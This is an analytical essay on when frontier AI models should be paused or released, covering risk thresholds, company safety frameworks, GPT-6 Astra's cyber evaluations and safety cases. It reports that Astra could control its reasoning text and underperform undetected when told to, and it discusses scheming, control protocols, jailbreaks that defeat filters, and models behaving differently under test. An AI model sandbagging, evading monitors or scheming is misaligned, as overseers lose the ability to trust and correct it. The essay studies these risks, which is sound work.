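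Bostrom's simplest calculation counts only average life expectancy. By that measure, launching superintelligence looks worthwhile at up to a 97% chance of disaster, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out at 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that a middle-aged person might have left. Most people would refuse to swap 40 years for that chance, and they would not be making a mistake, since the average doesn't reflect that nearly everyone who takes the gamble dies. His later models allow for this by giving less weight to each additional year.

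Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote his reply, is one of the people this argument is supposed to help. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is a little more cautious than that label suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out factors relevant to an overall judgement, including the aim of minimising existential risk.

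### What developers can do with extra time

The formula only favours waiting if *q* is lower than *p*, so the developer has to use the wait to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 were weak on this point, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, and researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares working with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

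This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about other kinds of preparation. In 2023, developers could have improved the security of their weights and governments could have written laws without a deceptive model to experiment on. Amodei also runs a company that would have had to slow down.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows how much depends on the productivity of safety research. He starts from the AI Futures Project's guess that 18 months of full-speed development, beginning when AI can fully automate software engineering, would bring a 75% chance of losing control of the AI. In one alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace while spare computing power still goes to safety. This would cut the risk to 8%. Customers would lose all the service they would have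 received in the first two years, which is 13% of the value of five years of service.

The 8% figure depends on the assumption that safety research is productive enough for the company to keep the monthly risk under a fixed limit and finish no more than a year late. In Gan's main scenario, 2.9 months of safety research using all the company's computing power halves the danger, and the company needs nearly six halvings before it can safely have its most advanced model. If the research were much less productive, the same protection could take years. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the 8% is an estimate of what might be possible rather than a forecast.

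Gan also separates the danger of having a model from the danger of building the next one. A pause in training removes only the second. Existing models can still cause harm throughout the pause, so if a company keeps using them and does no safety research, people could be less protected than they expect.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Research may be more productive later, when the models are more like the ones people fear, but until then nobody benefits from it. A late pause also can't undo an accident that has already happened. Amodei's argument that 2023 was too early therefore doesn't establish how close to the danger a developer can safely get before pausing.

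### Delayed medicine and lessons from use

Delay matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Deaths caused by a delay are as irreversible as deaths in a catastrophe, so the formula should count them too. If a month's delay caused 10,000 deaths, each valued at $10 million, *B* would rise from $10 billion to $110 billion. The 25-month wait in the example would shrink to just over two months. For a catastrophe that killed everyone alive, the longest wait would fall from 167 years to about 15.

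Delaying one model by a month will usually cause far fewer deaths than delaying all of medicine by a month. Scientists can keep using existing models, and new treatments still need years of clinical trials, however quickly someone finds the drug. A developer can also give medical researchers access to the model while withholding it from the public. The argument that delay causes deaths is much stronger against a long halt to all AI progress, which would also hold back later models that might lead to cures.

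*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that as far as its writers know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they would put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends speed on behalf of patients, though nobody seems to have asked patients whether they would accept a delay either.

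Waiting can also slow learning about a model's faults. A company's testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try. OpenAI has long defended gradual public release, which it calls iterative deployment, partly for this reason. If most problems appear only in use, a model held back for another six months may still be released with most of its faults undiscovered.

Learning from use works best when problems start small. If a chatbot gives bad advice, users complain and the developer can correct it. If someone uses a model to build a biological weapon, the developer may not clearly see the danger until the catastrophe happens. Developers can also learn a lot without a public release. The breach of Hugging Face in July happened during OpenAI's own testing and did little economic damage, yet it was one of the two events that persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. Learning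 from use is therefore a better argument for giving some people access than for giving it to everyone at once.

### Whether a pause would ever end

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says that people worry far too much about stopping AI by mistake. She thinks too much regulation would do only a tiny fraction of the harm of too little, and that most bad regulation would just slow AI down. The invented numbers support her view, at least for a temporary delay. Ten needless years at $10 billion a month would cost $1.2 trillion, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everyone alive is an expected loss of $8 trillion. The comparison looks very different if AI would have saved many lives in those years, or if the delay never ended.

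Grace thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. She compares the fear of one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and later generations can decide when to restart.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) takes almost the opposite view. Progress in AI currently depends on huge investments, and investors keep paying because they expect progress to continue. A pause could break that confidence and start an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, so humanity should take its chance now.

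Markets do lose confidence suddenly, so the fear about investment has some basis. But an AI winter would not necessarily be permanent. Better chips make it cheaper to train a given model, so the money needed for a restart would fall each year. Existing models would also keep earning revenue during a pause in training. The evidence from 2026 is thin, but investors do not seem to treat every delay as the start of a collapse, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay.

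Political bans may be harder to end than investment slumps. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning for more than two decades, and few people are trying to lift the bans. Demand for AI is far greater, so a permanent ban that few people contest is less likely. But a worldwide halt would need powerful bodies to enforce it, and they might not want to give up their power. Reece (2026) quotes a writer in the technology newsletter Stratechery who finds global regulation of intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice". He values living freely as well as surviving. People who share that view would count lost freedom among the harms of a pause, and *B* doesn't include it if it measures only missed services.

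Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes this danger seriously but still wants society to build the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. This applies the idea of option value to a whole society. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries that international limits could concentrate power or help authoritarian governments. An agreement would also need a way to approve further progress once it was safe enough, which he thinks is harder to design than a simple halt. For example, countries might have to share secret algorithms to judge each other's models. An agreement that covered only how to stop would strengthen the case of people who fear a permanent ban.

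### A sudden jump after a pause

During a temporary pause in training, chips and research ideas may continue to accumulate, a build-up known as an overhang. If developers then used all of them at once, AI could improve faster than it would have without the pause, and society would have no chance to get used to the steps in between.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what else stops. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that paused for a year would have four times as much when it restarted. If it devoted its usual share to research, that research would go twice as fast as before the pause. A six-week delay would add only about 17% to its computing power and 8% to its research speed. An overhang is therefore a weak objection to delays like those of 2026 and a more serious one to a halt of several years, especially if chip factories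 keep running.

Developers could also restart more slowly. After a year's wait, a company in Gan's scenario can develop at the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for safety research or customers. But someone would have to enforce that limit on computing power when companies were most eager to make up for lost time. Carlsmith points out that better algorithms are much harder to monitor or prevent than large stocks of chips, so regulators might not know how big a jump in capabilities to expect.

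## At what level of risk should a model be held back?

Most large developers set limits in advance and promise to act when a model crosses one, because weighing costs and benefits afresh for every model would usually leave the decision to people who are about to launch a product. The limits can be on the risk itself or on what the model can do.

A risk threshold sets how likely and severe a harm can be before the developer must hold the model back. For example, the limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses the model to kill more than 50 people. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they are easier to test. A company can check whether a model gives good laboratory advice, but not how many people will die as a result, because that depends on how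 many people want such a weapon, how skilled they are and whether the safeguards stop them.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would bring a model to that level, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. But a capability threshold chosen without a risk threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody can explain why the limit is set at helping novices rather than, say, biology graduates. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar order in established risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies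 or measures any hazard.

### Limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

Other dangerous industries put numbers on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. American and European regulators want any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash of a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they put at about one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001).

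These limits apply to one reactor, one type of failure or one site, so the total risk depends on how many there are. If 440 reactors, roughly the number in the world, were all exactly at the American benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about every 23 years on average. Similarly, ten AI models that each added a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would together add about 1 in 1,000 a year.

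Engineers can defend such small numbers because they know how often pumps, valves and engines fail, and can combine those rates to estimate how often a whole system will. AI developers have no comparable record, and they must also account for criminals who deliberately look for ways around safeguards. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a plane crash, so a limit borrowed from aviation or nuclear power might be too lax. SB 53 doesn't set a probability limit, since it specifies the size of a catastrophe but requires only that the risk be "material".

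### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a new model leads to a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose also that 20 people or groups attempt one each year, and that the developer's safeguards stop 99% of them from getting any useful help. Call the amount by which the model's help raises one actor's chance of success δ (delta). The added risk is the number of actors, times δ, times the 1% whom the safeguards miss:

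20 × δ × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001

This gives δ ≤ 0.0005, so the model must not raise any actor's chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 1.05%.

Changing one guess at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable rise in each actor's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 actors a year | 1 in 200 |
| 200 actors a year | 1 in 20,000 |
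| Safeguards stop 99.9% | 1 in 200 |
| Safeguards stop 90% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Safeguards stop 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Society tolerates 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 |
| Society tolerates 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 200,000 |

The tolerated risk is a choice, but nobody knows well how many actors there are or how strong the safeguards are. If the number of actors and the share that the safeguards miss could each be ten times higher or lower than the example assumes, the answer could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200,000. A developer could release a very helpful model if the answer were 1 in 20, but hardly any capable model if it were 1 in 200,000.

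The 99% is probably the most doubtful guess. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated a 50% failure rate against sophisticated attackers, which would put the limit at 1 in 100,000. The 99% also has to be the share of attackers stopped, whereas developers often measure the share of requests blocked. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each harmful request, and each try is independent, someone who sends 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

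Measuring δ is just as hard. Testers could ask people to attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, with and without the model. But even if nobody could succeed without the model, testers would need about 6,000 people to try with it and all fail to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1 in 2,000. A trial that large would be expensive, so developers use cheaper substitutes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples of these substitutes in biology. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory skill for its "High" level, which concerns help for novices. It sets the limit on three of them near the score that beats 80% of experts, and on the fourth at the score experts reach by consensus. On a test of 322 virology questions, the limit was 31% and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed the limit on three of the four tests, though on one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct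 answers. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

The next level, "Critical", covers helping experts make something new, or doing the work with no human involved, and experience is even less of a guide there. OpenAI set the limits for three of its four tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the limit on all four. The tests are reasonable, but a score on a protein-prediction task doesn't correspond to any stated chance of a pandemic. The experts judged what risk is acceptable without anyone asking them to put a number on it.

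### What the developers' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. The table shows Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company tests | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
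| Example of a biological threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What triggers a halt | A model crosses a threshold before the required safeguards are ready | The same | The same |
| What the halt covers | Release and training | Release at High; development and internal use as well at Critical | Release and development, with reviews of some large-scale internal use |
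| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, so its column overstates what would now stop a training run. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document showing how it meets new legal requirements, but kept the older framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had concluded that it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment.

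OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a new model doesn't look safer merely because an earlier one already gives dangerous advice. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but the company doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe or how likely that harm must be.

Other companies' commitments to stop are less complete. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere has neither. A company whose policy covers only deployment could find a dangerous ability in a half-trained model and keep training it without breaking that policy.

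A halt also ends when the company thinks its safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objects that it mostly doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The critique concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That may be a bit harsh, since OpenAI did slow its work on Astra, but outsiders couldn't predict from the framework how long the slowdown would last or what would end it.

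### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical, the higher one, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

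OpenAI applied the stricter rules to Astra while the rating was only a possibility, which makes sense for a limit meant to protect training as well as release. But tests can detect an ability only after training has produced it, so a developer that wants safeguards in place from the start has to set its threshold below the level it fears.

The evidence about Astra came from several kinds of test. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that Astra had partly memorised the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on that too, using two other flaws that nobody had reported.

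OpenAI's own experts also had Astra try to break into a browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found new flaws in the operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

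Results from Irregular, an outside tester, were less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results could have supported rating Astra only High, on the grounds that it had not beaten "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

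The Critical label allowed release but required OpenAI to have safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself, both during and after development. For example, Astra had to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely. OpenAI wrote an internal report on the safeguards, and the public saw a summary. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

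In effect, OpenAI accepted a much more capable model and relied on safeguards to keep the risk down. In the biological example, if a model raised each actor's chance of success by 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99% of actors to keep within the same limit. OpenAI did not say what figure it needed for Astra, so outsiders can't compare its test results with a target. One safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had also become less dependable. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

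### The UK's test of both Astra models

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a separate check on the cyber rating, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It was meant to be much harder than the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, which Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete in April.

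Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted he had expected the network to hold out much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

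The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but almost no evidence of what a member of the public could do with them. It would be more relevant if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

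The derivation treats the number of actors as fixed, but far more people can afford an attack that costs $168 in computing than one that needs a team of experts. A more capable model can therefore raise both δ and the number of people who try. OpenAI's scale also doesn't capture progress beyond Critical, its highest level. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job in about a third of the time and at 40% of the cost, but both models count as Critical.

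GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when the institute published its results. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its launch, but the public learned the result about two weeks after the launch. Such outside testing can confirm a developer's rating, but it can't help the public judge a release decision if the results come out after the release.

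### How an outside study scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted the policy, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

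Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice in each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

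Governance has the biggest gap and arguably the easiest to close, since companies can copy banks' use of internal audits and risk officers without new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision.

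The percentages are based on written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. SaferAI's researchers also helped develop the ideal they measured companies against, so a different group might have chosen other criteria or weights. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic prevents 34% of the risk. The study's specific findings are more useful than its scores, and the most important one here is the missing definition of acceptable risk.

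### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no point in asking for numbers. If the acceptable δ can move from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200,000 when two guesses change, a published risk threshold may look more precise than it is. It might even help a careless company, because an executive who wants to launch could make the permitted δ ten times larger by raising the assumed strength of the safeguards from 99% to 99.9%. A plain rule against helping novices make weapons looks harder to manipulate.

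But a company that releases a model without stating a limit has still accepted some level of risk. Suppose it believes that 20 actors will try to cause a catastrophe each year, that its safeguards will stop 99% of them, and that the model raises the chance of success by 1 in 100 for each actor who gets past the safeguards. It is then accepting an added chance of catastrophe of 1 in 500 a year. Leaving that number out of its policy makes the company's guesses harder to question, without improving them or reducing the risk. Stelling and colleagues make much the same argument, and add that a stated limit makes it easier to notice when a company later weakens its standards.

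The reply is convincing, because outsiders can ask for the evidence behind a move from 99% to 99.9% only if the company has written its assumptions down.

 

Developers can also account for uncertainty by running the calculation with pessimistic values as well as their best guesses. If a model stays within the limit even with 200 actors and safeguards that stop only 90% of them, the exact figures hardly matter. If it passes only with the most favourable guesses, the developer has a good reason to hold it back and find out more about whichever guess decides the result. The capability threshold can then be a simple rule that staff apply quickly, and the developer can publish the calculation that supports it.

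No experiment can show whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide that. At present each company decides for itself, although most people who would bear the risk are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

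## What would show that a model is safe enough to release?

A developer that has set a limit on risk still has to work out whether its model stays within that limit. Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and oil rigs have the same problem, and many of them write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

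### Safety cases in other industries

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, explains how it meets that goal.

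A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects them, and a list of assumptions. Suppose a railway company claims that a new train can stop within 800 metres. Its evidence is a set of test runs, and the company argues that those runs are a fair sample of ordinary journeys. It also has to state its assumptions, for example that the rails never get icier than they were during the tests.

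It is easy to present evidence for a safety claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI template for doing this with the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low test score can't establish that claim without an explanation of why a real attacker wouldn't get more out of the model than the testers did.

A safety case can also become a formality, which engineers call "paper safety". A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed it.

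This method is harder to apply to AI than to a train or a reactor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional methods rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. A developer may connect the same model to new tools every month, and users keep finding abilities that nobody planned.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have also borrowed only part of the method. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers base their case on design decisions made over years, and use tests to check those decisions. The criticism is fair where developers know what their decisions do, as with filtering dangerous material out of training data or securing the weights. It is harder to act on elsewhere, because no engineer can yet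 trace a model's honesty to particular training decisions the way an aircraft designer can trace a wing's strength to its design.

### Three arguments for releasing a model

The simplest argument for release is that the model can't do the harm. If a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon even when testers try hard to get it, its safeguards hardly matter. This argument suits weak models and gets less useful each year. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as able to help novices with known biological threats, so it needs a different argument for that danger.

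A developer can instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm. Refusals, filters and account bans guard against misuse, while monitoring and limits on what the model can reach guard against a model that might act against its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing safeguards with a red team, a group that tries to break them. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but the paper acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

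The last argument is that the model could do the harm but wouldn't try. This applies mainly to loss of control, since in cases of misuse the user is the one trying to cause harm. It is the hardest argument to support, because a deceptive model would try to look like an honest one.

### A worked example for biology

Suppose a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and the developer wants to keep the added risk of a catastrophic attack below 1 in 10,000 a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. The safeguards don't have to be unbreakable, as long as getting past them takes so long that almost every novice gives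 up the attempt.

A simplified version of their calculation is:

added risk per year = attempts per year × share who persist × chance of success

Clymer and colleagues use curves rather than single numbers because the chance of success rises with the time spent. They also subtract the risk that would exist without the model. For simplicity, suppose that no novice could succeed without the model.

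Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices make an attempt each year, and anyone who gets 200 useful answers from the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, they get ten answers a day, so the work takes 20 days. All of them are willing to spend that long, so the risk is 1 in 50 a year. If the red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes 120 days. If only one novice in 250 would keep going that long, the risk falls to 1 in 12,500 a year, just inside the limit.

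The developer needs several claims to get there.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious biological risk only by helping novices with known pathogens | Capability tests and expert judgement | The tests brought out everything the model can do |
| The safeguards cost a novice at least 100 days | Red-team trials | The red team is at least as capable as real novices and tried the right requests |
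| Only 1 novice in 250 would persist for 120 days | Expert judgement | Experts can predict the patience of people they have never met |
| If the safeguards fail, the developer fixes them before a novice can finish | Continued red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws | Someone notices the failure in time |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Tests of the model's behaviour | The model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test |

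The figure for persistence has the least evidence behind it, but the 100 days are the weakest part of the argument, because a universal jailbreak could suddenly eliminate them. Such a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on any request, and anyone can copy it. If someone posted one online, the risk would return to 1 in 50, 200 times the limit. A red team can't rule this out before release, since far more people will be looking for jailbreaks afterwards.

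The safety case therefore depends on how fast the developer reacts. Clymer and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to correct a dangerous release within a month, and to restrict access if nothing else works. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow in the invented example, where a novice needs only 20 days once the safeguards have failed. Anyone who starts in the first ten days can finish before a fix on day 30. Those attempts alone add a risk of about 1 in 1,800, more than five times the annual limit.

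Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose values that err on the safe side. The exercise is still useful because a developer that had only measured how often its filters block bad requests might never have asked whether it could fix them in under 20 days.

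### The burden of proof

Suppose the experts in the example can't agree whether one novice in 250 would persist or one in 25. The higher figure would put the risk at 1 in 1,250, eight times the limit. When the developer can release the model then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it must hold the model back until it has better evidence or stronger safeguards, which could take several years. If someone else has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it on the planned date, because nobody can prove the danger either.

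A practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the logs and the staff. Each month of waiting also costs it money, so it has an incentive to collect the evidence quickly. If outsiders carry the burden, the developer benefits from not looking too hard for risks. But nobody can prove a model harmless, and a sufficiently strict judge could hold back any capable model forever.

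British safety law takes a middle position. Operators must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they can stop only when the next precaution would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. In the earlier example, which justified a wait of up to 25 months, a dollar of cost counted the same as a dollar of prevented loss. If "grossly" meant three times as much, the longest justified wait would be 75 months.

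At present, frontier developers mostly have to convince only themselves that a model is safe enough to release, as OpenAI did with Astra. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company would have to convince outside auditors before deploying a model, and halt development until it had dealt with their objections (Westover 2026, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*).

### System cards and risk reports

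Developers usually publish a system card, which describes one model's test results and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of a company's models and practices more broadly. Both contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need, but readers often have to work out the argument for themselves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos.

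On biology, Anthropic combines two of the arguments. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so it relies on Fable's safeguards there. For new weapons, it makes an inability argument, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop them. In response, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable.

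Anthropic relies on safeguards to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, so Anthropic left a margin for error by setting Fable's filters to block some harmless requests too. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but how reassuring that is depends on how long and how hard people had looked.

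Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour leads to catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cyber tests had made it less certain. It is a good sign that Anthropic changed the rating in response to new evidence. But it released the model anyway, and it gives no number for either label in its summary of the ratings, so readers can't tell how much worse the rating would have had to be to stop the release.

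Anthropic also rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The model was well below the level of the company's human researchers, its effect on the speed of research was in line with current trends, and outside tests by METR supported these findings. Later that month, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Both statements can be true, because the current trend may itself be steep. But someone who read only the card would probably not have guessed that the company's chief executive was about to call for slower progress. A safety case would have had to state what rate of acceleration was safe and why.

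Anthropic used the safeguards argument again on 9 November, writing in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's protections allow the company to offer it to everyone. Three weeks later, it announced the pause in releases over its misuse classifiers. The paused models may well be more dangerous than Fable 5.2, in which case there is no contradiction. But without a stated standard, outsiders can't check whether the classifiers were good enough for one model and too weak for the next.

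### Greenblatt's calculation

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. By his standard, a safety case would have to show that the total existential risk a company causes over its lifetime stays below about 0.25%. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of showing this if they build such AI within four years.

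His main worry is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims and behaves well to avoid being caught. He starts out thinking that scheming is reasonably likely in AI this capable. He could imagine lowering his estimate to around 3% if everything researchers learned about the model was favourable, but he gives only about a 15% chance of the evidence being that good.

Lowering the probability that a model is scheming from 3% to 0.25% takes further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Greenblatt's best hope is control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that would keep even a scheming model from doing serious damage. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control can't reduce risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it can't achieve even a fourfold reduction without doing so.

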